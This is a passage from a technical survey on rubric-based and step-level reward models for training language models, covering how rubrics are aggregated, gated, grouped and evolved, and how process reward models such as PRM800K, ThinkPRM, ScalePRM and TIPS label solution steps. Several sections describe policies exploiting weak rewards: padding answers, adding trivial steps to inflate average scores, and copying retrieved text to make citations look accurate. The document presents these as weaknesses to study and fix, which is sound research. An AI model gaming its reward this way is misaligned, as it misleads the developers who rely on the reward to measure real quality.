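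In a weighted sum, points earned on other criteria can offset a penalty. The penalty would have to be greater than 5 to keep every answer with the bad advice below the thin one, and greater than 10 to keep them all below a blank page. HealthBench doesn't allow weights below −10, so when the positive items add up to more than 10, no single penalty can bring an otherwise complete answer down to the score of a blank page.

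Scores can fall below zero, and developers handle this differently. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* sets every negative score to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero and applies the floor only to the average. The choice hardly matters for reporting a benchmark result, but it does matter for training, because if every negative score becomes zero, a useless answer and a dangerous one get the same reward.

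GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so dividing every reward for a prompt by the same denominator doesn't change the advantages. The denominator matters only when the developer clips scores or adds another term to the reward, such as a length penalty.

Developers can set the weights by hand, learn them from preference data or adjust them during training. The exact values may not matter much. Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 0.376 without weights and 0.372 with them. But the judge in those runs gave one overall score, so the weights were only guidance in its prompt.

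*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still influence the reward unequally. This happens when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. If it gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first criterion moves the reward four times as far.

### One score for the whole rubric

The formula above is explicit aggregation, in which the judge rules on each criterion and a program adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its weights and gives one rating, which Gunjal and colleagues took from 1 to 10 and rescaled. They trained policies both ways, with rubrics from two different writers:

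| Reward | HealthBench, o3-mini rubrics | HealthBench, GPT-4o rubrics | GPQA Diamond, o3-mini rubrics (%) | GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sum | 0.256 | 0.298 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| Implicit rating | 0.311 | 0.319 | 38.6 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation in all four comparisons, by 2 to 5.5 points on HealthBench and by 5 to 6 on GPQA. The GPQA differences are unreliable because repeated evaluations of one policy varied by up to 5 points. More notably, the explicit sum gained little over using no rubric. It scored 0.256 with o3-mini's rubrics, compared with 0.249 for the judge without a rubric. The researchers suggest that a judge can balance the criteria to suit each prompt, which fixed weights can't do.

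*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and changed only the aggregation, keeping every criterion word for word. They measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training. The second set covers, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it.

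| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Explicit sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped, each group all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The implicit rating beat the explicit sum by almost 11 points on appropriateness and nearly 3 on coverage, and the result held in a model twice the size. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points. Every trained policy in the table also scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one because they had all learned to pad their answers, though implicit aggregation made the drop smaller.

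There is a respectable argument on the other side. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a rubric gives partial credit, which helps early in training when nearly every answer is bad and the policy needs to know which are less bad. Separate verdicts may also average out the judge's mistakes. If the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the total is

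$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For weights of 5, 3 and 2, this gives $M_{\text{eff}} = 100/38 \approx 2.6$, so the three verdicts reduce noise about as well as 2.6 equally weighted ones. But a single misreading of an answer will probably make several verdicts wrong together, and such errors don't average out. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't compare their method with a holistic judge.

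On present evidence, the implicit rating trains better policies, at least in medicine and at these small sizes, but nobody can check the sum. A developer who sees a 7 can't tell which items the answer missed, or whether the judge used the rubric at all. DeepSeek-GRM had the same weakness when its scores didn't follow its own weights. The judge in Bhattarai and colleagues' system falls between the two approaches, since it reads the whole rubric in one call but returns points for each criterion.

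### Compound items and double counting

One of the sample rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues shows several ways for a list to go wrong. The question concerns a man weighing 65 kg with severe acidosis, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The items, shortened, are these:

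| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 |
| Explains that correction is only partial at first, to avoid overcorrecting | 4 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before noting the lower dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 |
| Gives only the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

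The item on patient data covers several values at once. An answer that uses the weight and the pH but not the two gas values is half right, but a judge can only answer yes or no, so one judge may pass it and another fail it. The item on the steps has the same problem, since an answer can show the steps without mentioning the lower dose.

The rubric also counts a single calculation several times. Applying the formula, showing the steps and using the patient's weight are all parts of that calculation, and together they account for 11 of the 22 positive points.

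Suppose an answer works out 780 mEq correctly but recommends giving all of it within four hours, with no warning. It earns 5 points for the formula, 3 for the patient data and 2 for the base deficit, and loses 1, for a total of 9 out of 22, or 0.41. If the judge is lenient about the steps, it gets 12 points, or 0.55. A short answer that recommends about 150 mEq and explains why earns 5 + 4 points, also 0.41. With the printed weights, the dangerous answer therefore ties with the safe one or beats it. The instructions for writing these rubrics describe an essential item as one without which "the response is invalid", but when points are summed, an answer that misses an essential item only misses out on that item's points.

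The wording of pitfalls can also distort the reward. In their explicit sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, so an answer gains by satisfying them. This works only if each item describes something good, such as avoiding misinformation. But their prompt told the rubric writer to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a judge that took such an item literally would reward the mistake it describes. Dropping the pitfalls did no harm in one of their tests (0.384 without them and 0.372 with them). The researchers attributed this to models being poor at predicting which mistakes others will make.

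### Keeping a fatal error fatal

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* directly measures what a sum rewards, without any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the explicit sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, name one more relevant item and score well above the original.

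One way to stop this is a gate, which counts the weighted sum only if the answer passes its essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below half, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. In the tablets example, if "does not tell her to skip doses" were essential, the answer with the bad advice would get zero, however much else it covered.

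*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a milder remedy, which is to put related criteria into groups that must hold together. A group scores 1 if the answer meets all of its positive criteria and avoids all of its pitfalls, and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the total of its criteria's weights, with the minus signs on pitfalls dropped. If group $k$ has score $S_k$ and weight $W_k$, the reward is

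$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k S_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$ Suppose the pitfall about skipping tablets goes into a group with the first criterion, on damage without symptoms. That group weighs 9 and the other two items weigh 3 and 2, for a total of 14. The thin answer now scores 9/14, or 0.64. The answer with the bad advice scores 3/14, or 0.21, and adding the sentence on side effects only brings it to 0.36. The two answers no longer change places.

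The researchers' full method also rewrites each group of criteria as one description, with a clause naming something that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. With that clause, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered its score by 5.8 points, whereas the explicit sum had raised it by 0.3. The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so strengths in one group can make up for failure in another.

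Some criteria make sense only if another criterion is met. For example, an answer should get credit for explaining how to take a drug only if it's the right drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles this by computing the reward from a graph of the dependencies between criteria instead of a flat list.

All-or-nothing rules also have a drawback, because they can give every rollout in a group the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. In a test of the grouping method that put all the criteria into a single group, this happened in about two thirds of the groups of rollouts. A strict gate can have the same effect on a hard prompt by giving every attempt a reward of zero.

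### Criteria that every answer passes or fails

A criterion can be useless for training even when the rollouts' total scores differ. If all eight rollouts for a prompt explain that high blood pressure does damage without symptoms, each gets the same 5 points. Those points cancel out of the advantages, so the update is the same as it would have been without that criterion. The same happens when all eight miss it.

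The criteria on which rollouts still differ can then have more influence than their weights suggest. Suppose all eight rollouts meet the first two criteria, none commits the pitfall, and one also covers side effects. That one scores 1.0 and the others 0.8. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if one rollout scored 1.0 and the other seven scored 0. The side-effects criterion carries a fifth of the points but determines the whole update.

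As the policy improves, all rollouts earn full credit on more of the criteria. *RARE* (2026) tracked the share of its initial criteria on which all eight rollouts had at some point earned full credit. That share rose throughout training, and faster towards the end. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes the same problem and rewards the rubric writer for producing criteria that still work.

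Evolving rubrics replace criteria that no longer separate better answers from worse ones. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used them to train an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Each prompt starts with criteria based on a web search, and these stay in force throughout training. At every training step, a model reads all the rollouts for the prompt and proposes new criteria. Some reward strengths the list doesn't yet cover, and others penalize faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. After scoring, a program removes any added criterion on which all the rollouts got the same score, ranks the other added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a fixed number from the top.

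*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for questions about sound recordings, and has the model reweight the remaining criteria at each step.

The benefit looks real but modest. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. How they produced the initial criteria mattered about as much. After 500 steps, the average was 56.7 with criteria from a web search, 55.6 with criteria a model wrote from memory, and 54.8 with a single general rubric. The last score was almost the same as the policy's starting score of 54.7.

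Ranking criteria by variance also has a drawback for safety. A yes-or-no criterion varies most when half the rollouts meet it. A criterion that checks for an error therefore ranks low if the error appears in only one rollout in eight, and is dropped if the error appears in none. If the policy starts making that error later, nothing will penalise it until the model that proposes criteria proposes one for it again. The permanent criteria in *DR Tulu* give some protection, whereas Yu and colleagues carry over only the criteria that survive each round.

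### Writing once, judging many times

Preparing a rubric in advance also reduces the compute needed for judging. Suppose writing a rubric takes $R$ units of compute, judging an answer by it takes $J$, and a prompt has $N$ answers. A judge that writes fresh criteria for every answer uses $N(R+J)$ units, while one with a fixed rubric uses $R+NJ$. With 16 answers and $R=J=1$, the totals are 32 and 17 units. If a stronger model writes the rubrics and $R$ rises to 10, the totals are 176 and 26. The saving grows each time training returns to the same prompt, because the rubric can be reused.

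Bhattarai and colleagues used a model with 120 billion parameters to write their rubrics once and a model with 20 billion to do the judging. Each training step used 64 prompts with 32 rollouts each, so it required 2,048 calls to the judge, which took up most of the running time. Explicit aggregation can require even more calls if each criterion is judged separately. With an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, 16 rollouts need 120 calls, compared with 16 for an implicit rating.

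Liu and colleagues timed Rubric-RM against other judges on 100 prompts:

| Judge | Seconds for 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7 billion parameters | 26 |
| Rubric-RM, two models of 8 billion | 131 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion (two versions) | 171 and 260 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7 billion | 203 |
| RM-R1, 14 billion (two versions) | 323 and 382 |

Rubric-RM was faster than every other judge except JudgeLRM, which averaged only 53.8% on the accuracy tests. Rubric-RM's time includes writing a new rubric for each prompt, but it is still fast because its rubrics and judgments are short. The rubric depends only on the prompt, so a developer can store it and reuse it for every later answer to that prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't time rubric writing and judging separately, so it's unclear how much time reuse would save.

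Evolving rubrics lose part of this saving because a model has to write them again at every step, though only once for each group of rollouts. The model that writes them doesn't have to be large. Shao and colleagues replaced the two OpenAI models that wrote and applied their rubrics with the 8-billion-parameter model the policy had started from. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the OpenAI models.

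## How a reward model checks a solution step by step

A process reward model judges every step of a solution, so unlike a rubric, it can show where the solution went wrong. Nearly all research on these models concerns mathematics, where each line depends on earlier ones and the result can be checked against an answer key.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Most researchers split solutions at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) told theirs to leave a blank line between steps. Neither method guarantees that a step contains exactly one inference. A step with three calculations gets a single label even if only one is wrong, and a step that only restates the question also gets a label. AdaptiveStep, which Zheng, Zhu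 and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, instead splits solutions according to the model's confidence.

The sentences in the explanation of blood-pressure tablets don't form a chain of reasoning. The information about side effects, for example, doesn't follow from the information about damage to arteries. The explanation's worst fault may also be a missing warning, which wouldn't appear in any of the sentences being checked.

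### What makes a step correct

For PRM800K, people labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a wrong step more strictly, as one whose conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before.

Steps after the first mistake are harder to label, because a step can follow from the one before it and still be wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for 0 raised to a very large power. The solution confuses the base with the exponent and applies the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The last step gives the answer as 1, which follows from the previous line, but the correct answer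 is 0.

Lightman's team labelled steps only up to the first mistake, so they didn't have to judge the steps after it. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts those later steps as wrong too. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels prefixes, meaning the solution up to and including a given step. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the solution continues.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step's correctness in terms of the final answer. Its axioms state that a solution reaches the right answer if and only if all its steps are correct. A step is therefore correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition is precise, but the axioms rule out solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake, which do occur.

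A step's correctness also differs from its value, which is the chance that a solution continuing from that step will end in the right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the two could be unrelated. A correct step can lead to a dead end, and a capable model can recover from a wrong one. Much of the trouble with automatic step labels comes from treating a measure of value as a measure of correctness.

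### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution. If step $j$ of $n$ has score $r_j$, the usual choices are the product, the minimum, the average and the last score:

$$\prod_{j=1}^n r_j, \qquad \min_j r_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n r_j, \qquad r_n$$

Lightman and colleagues used the product. It equals the probability that every step is correct, provided each $r_j$ is the probability that step $j$ is correct given that the earlier ones are. Three invented solutions show how the choices differ:

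| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, each scored 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12 steps, each scored 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12 steps, the second scored 0.30 and the rest 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The product of the step scores penalises length, so it depends on how the solution is divided into steps. The minimum avoids this, but it is the same for one doubtful step as for six equally doubtful ones. A fatal mistake barely lowers the average in a long solution, so a policy could keep its score high by adding trivial steps. The last score is reliable only if it covers the whole solution up to that point. A model that judges prefixes should still count the second step's mistake when it scores the last step, so the final score would be low instead of 0.99.

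All of these are in use. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last score when testing a scalar process model. Fan and colleagues first discard the solutions that their model judges wrong overall, then choose the remaining solution with the highest average score.

### Let's Verify Step by Step

Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between labels on steps and labels on answers for school arithmetic. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), many more labels and harder competition problems (the MATH dataset). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

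The test used 500 held-out problems, with 1,860 solutions sampled for each. The process model's top choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model got 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

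The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a more controlled comparison. They used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained small models on identical solutions, changing only the labels. The models trained on step labels performed best at every training set size. Choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

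These numbers are now out of date. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scores 83.6% on MATH with a single attempt. The 2023 reward models also wrote no reasoning, so the 2023 result doesn't settle whether step verdicts are better than a reasoning judge's single verdict on the whole solution.

### Labels from people

Researchers check all other labels against human labels, but human labels are expensive and need skilled annotators. The human labels in PRM800K also cover only the mistakes of one model from 2023, and newer models may make different ones.

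Wrong steps are rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) took 150 solutions from PRM800K and found errors in 129 of their 1,152 steps, or 11.2%. A judge that passed every step would be right almost 89% of the time. ProcessBench therefore uses an F1 score, which is zero for a judge that passes everything. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first wrong step and the share of error-free solutions that it passes.

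### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces the annotators with a second model, the completer. To label a step, the completer gets the solution up to that point and finishes it $T$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight attempts per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 attempts. OmegaPRM needs fewer because it uses a divide-and-conquer search to find the first error. If testing four well-chosen partial solutions is enough to find it, the same solution takes 32 attempts at eight each.

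Rollouts estimate how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a given step, so the labels depend on which model completes the solution. Wang and colleagues show this with a problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution so far wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from there and gets an answer with fractions. A strong one corrects the factors to 19 and 7 after getting numbers that aren't whole, and reaches the right answer, 205, so the faulty step is labeled correct.

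Stronger completers cause more wrong steps to be marked correct, because the hard rule passes a step if even one attempt succeeds. If a model recovers from a wrong step in 30% of its attempts, the probability that the step passes with eight attempts is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. If the model recovers half the time, the probability is 99.6%. A reasoning model that habitually rechecks its work will therefore mark nearly every step correct, including wrong ones.

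Weak completers make the opposite mistake and fail to reach the correct answer from sound steps. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels from four models with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions the completer could rarely solve. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved.

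The damage to the trained judge can be large. In the results that Fan and colleagues collect, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd labels scores 28.9 on ProcessBench, while a model of the same family and size trained on PRM800K scores 56.5.

There are several ways to reduce labeling errors. Wang's team kept only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agreed. In a test on 50 PRM800K questions, the labels were right 78.2% of the time with the weak completer, 83.4% with the strong one and 94.1% where the two agreed. But this filter drops the disputed steps, which may be the ones a reward model most needs to learn from.

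Ding's team divided each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capped the result at 1. If the completer solves a question in half its attempts and succeeds in 40% of attempts from a given step, the label becomes 0.8. This adjustment keeps every step of a hard question from getting a low label just because the question is hard. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses recovery by having a language model read each successful rollout. If the rollout succeeded by correcting the step being labeled, it counts as a failure for that step.

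These repairs all still need an answer key. For example, rollouts can't label an explanation written for a patient, because no program can check which continuations ended well.

### Labels from another model

A language model can also read the solution and label the steps without an answer key, but a reward model trained on these labels may learn to miss the same errors as the labeller. Developers often also label the steps using rollouts and keep only the labels on which both methods agree. One 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels filtered this way scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, well above the models trained on rollouts alone. For proofs, a formal proof checker can also supply labels, as in *LeanPRM* (2026).

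### ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues asked whether a model that already reasons at length needs many labels. They first tried three small DeepSeek-R1 models and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as judges without further training.

The untrained judges were unreliable. Changing a few words in the instruction could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points, and changing the task had a much larger effect. On a set of olympiad problems, QwQ scored 69.0 when prompted to find the first wrong step and 36.6 when prompted to give a verdict on every step. Many outputs contained no usable verdict. Sometimes the model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and sometimes it never finished.

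In one transcript, the 14-billion-parameter model checks a 16-step solution about a continued fraction. It finds an algebra mistake in step 6, which should have been enough to judge the solution, but then starts solving the problem itself. Its algebra correctly gives √2, but a faulty numerical estimate gives about 2.414, and the model alternates between the two without reaching a verdict. Its accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, and inaccurate ones were especially common at 7,000 to 8,000.

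To train a better judge, the team gave QwQ problems and solutions from PRM800K. The prompt told it to critique each step, mark it correct or incorrect, and stop at the first incorrect one. They sampled four verification chains for each solution and kept a chain only if:

- it gave a readable verdict on every step
- every verdict matched the human label
- it was no longer than 4,096 tokens

They also kept the numbers of right and wrong solutions roughly equal, and stopped at 1,000 chains. These chains contain about 8,100 step verdicts, of which 92% are "correct". Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU.

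In a published example, ThinkPRM checks a four-step calculation of the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block after a cube of side 1 is cut from one corner. It takes the steps in order, first recalculating the block's original area, 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40, and marking that step correct. The second step states that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM's output expresses doubt here, then describes the cube in the corner, counts the faces independently and confirms the step. The third step, that the area doesn't change, and the fourth, that the answer is 40, follow from the second.

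All four verdicts are right. Only the second needed thought, because the result depends on the cube being cut from a corner. A cube cut from the middle of a long edge would remove two faces and expose four, for an area of 42. ThinkPRM's chain ends by mentioning that cuts can sometimes change the surface area, then rules this out without a recount, so not everything in the chain is useful.

To get a score for the whole solution, a program adds the question "Is the solution correct?" after the chain and reads off the model's probabilities for the next word:

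$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

ThinkPRM therefore needs no rule for combining step scores. These are its results on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, where guessing scores 32.7:

| Base model | F1 before training | No usable verdict (%) | F1 after training | No usable verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 5.4 | 55.1 | 75.7 | 2.4 |
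| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 45.7 | 20.9 | 74.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 67.8 | 18.6 | 85.7 | 2.3 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 55.5 | 10.9 | 73.2 | 7.9 |

Part of the improvement comes from models completing the check more often, especially the smallest model. But that doesn't explain all of it, because on another part of the benchmark, QwQ's F1 score rose from 50.6 to 73.1 even though its share of unusable outputs also rose, from 7.9% to 15.1%.

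These scores seem to measure only whether the judge detects a mistake in a solution, since the untrained judges were prompted for a single yes or no. The official measure also requires the position of the first mistake. Fan's team reports 52.9 for the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM on the same part of the benchmark, so the model is much better at detecting mistakes than at locating them.

For comparison, Khalifa's team trained a scalar process model from the same base on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Both models had trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM was also better at choosing among sampled answers in other subjects, by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. The physics set has only 86 questions, so a difference of 8 points is about seven questions.

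ThinkPRM needs fewer human labels, but the count of 8,000 makes the saving look a little larger than it is, because it leaves out the labels the filter used to reject chains. The chains that passed the filter came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so ThinkPRM learned from that model as well as from people.

Step labels still mattered. The team tried a looser filter that kept every chain with a correct final verdict, even if its verdicts on earlier steps were wrong. This filter kept 128,000 chains, compared with 65,000 for the strict filter, but the judge trained on them was clearly worse. Many chains evidently reach the right final verdict despite wrong verdicts on earlier steps.

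ThinkPRM has a related weakness called step label interference. After it marks one step incorrect, it is more likely to mark later steps incorrect too. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor guide to how likely its judgments are to be correct.

### ScalePRM: labels from repeated checking

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used neither human labels nor an answer key. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times, and labeled each step with the majority verdict. They then randomly picked one of the written checks that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the results.

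This judge scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. A third version, whose labeller could see the correct final answer, scored 66.4. Rahman's team says seeing the answer didn't help more because it biased the labeller, which tended to pass flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the majority verdicts on 89% of steps and single checks on 76%. If errors in the 16 checks were independent, a majority vote would raise agreement from 76% to about 98%. The gap between 89% and 98% suggests that many errors recur across checks, so voting doesn't correct them.

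ScalePRM's judge can also supply the reward in training. One reward the team tested combines the share of steps marked correct, $k/n$, with the final verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A solution that the judge rejects still earns 0.36 if nine of its ten steps pass. The best result came from using only the final verdict of a judge that writes a reason for each step. A policy trained on that verdict averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with the answer key. ScalePRM needs an answer key only for testing, so it might be usable for work where none exists. Every test was in mathematics, however, so we don't know how reliable the majority verdicts would be there.

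### TIPS: step verdicts from a reward on the final verdict

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains the judge without labeled steps. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step itself and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the entire text. Training never checks the judge's step labels, but it reinforces reasoning that catches real mistakes because such reasoning leads to right verdicts more often.

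Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the official ProcessBench measure from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted as judges without special training, scored about 79, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. The written reasoning was essential. Training improved a related model's step verdicts by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give labels without reasoning first.

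The researchers support this with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ what the model has taken in before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ how often its final verdict is wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, the uncertainty left after a verdict with that error rate, and the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 10%, which makes the second term 0.47 bits, and the last term is 0.1 bits. Subtracting the last two terms from the first gives 0.33 bits, the least the reasoning must contain about the steps. If the step labels determine the outcome only loosely and the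 last term rises to 0.5 bits, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

Even at its best, the guarantee is weak, because a right-or-wrong outcome holds at most one bit of information, while identifying one wrong step among ten takes more than three. The inequality shows that the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but the evidence that it identifies the wrong step comes from the experiments.

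In those experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at final verdicts, but its verdicts on individual steps peaked early and then got worse. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both. Fan's team thinks the weaker model learned to recognize wrong solutions without identifying why they were wrong.

The gains were also smaller for AI agents, where the judge had to find the first bad action in a long task. The best model's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent often fails because it skipped a necessary action, in which case no step looks wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with written criteria, where a reward that depended mainly on the final choice made the verdicts on individual criteria worse. The method seems to work where one bad step ruins the answer, which is true of mathematics but not of a medical explanation.

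### AutoRubric: checkpoints shared by correct solutions

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns solution steps into grading criteria. It uses problems that combine text and images, such as one about a folding door made of rhombuses, where the correct answer is 20. One solution gets 20 by a simple division, halves it to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then answers 20 without explanation. An automatic checker rewards this solution as much as a sound one.

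For each problem, the team sampled eight solutions and kept those with the right final answer. If more than three remained, a language model compared them and listed the steps they had in common, on the theory that steps found in most correct solutions are essential and the others incidental. The result is a short rubric, with three or four checkpoints on average. During training, a judge checks how many of them a new solution meets, and the reward combines that share with the answer check:

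$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, for instance, a right answer that meets two of four checkpoints earns 0.85.

The team measured accuracy in the usual way and also strictly, counting an answer only if it agrees with the reasoning before it:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Strict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Answer check and a judge without a rubric | 53.1 | 49.4 |
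| Answer check and AutoRubric's checkpoints | 55.3 | 53.2 |

Most of the benefit is in strict accuracy, which suggests that the policy's reasoning came to match its answers more often. But strict accuracy doesn't test whether each reasoning step is sound. The judge also made each training step take about 40% longer.

The checkpoints cover 67% of the problems. The rest had too few correct solutions to compare, so the hardest problems got no guidance on steps. A valid but unusual method may miss the checkpoints. If most of the sampled solutions take the same unjustified shortcut, that shortcut becomes a requirement.

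### VeriGate: step scores when every answer fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every rollout fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every rollout on 45.6% of MATH problems. VeriGate uses step scores only in these cases. When some rollouts are right and others wrong, the reward comes from the automatic checker alone.

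When all the rollouts fail, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that rollout. It then standardises these sums over the whole group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Suppose the steps of two failed attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, 0.1, 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 for the first attempt and 1.1, 0.2, 0.1 for the second. Subtracting the mean of these six sums (0.75) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.65) gives advantages of +1.77, +0.38, −0.85 and +0.54, −0.85, −1.00. Both attempts begin with a step scored 0.9, but the first attempt's opening step gets more credit because a good step follows it.

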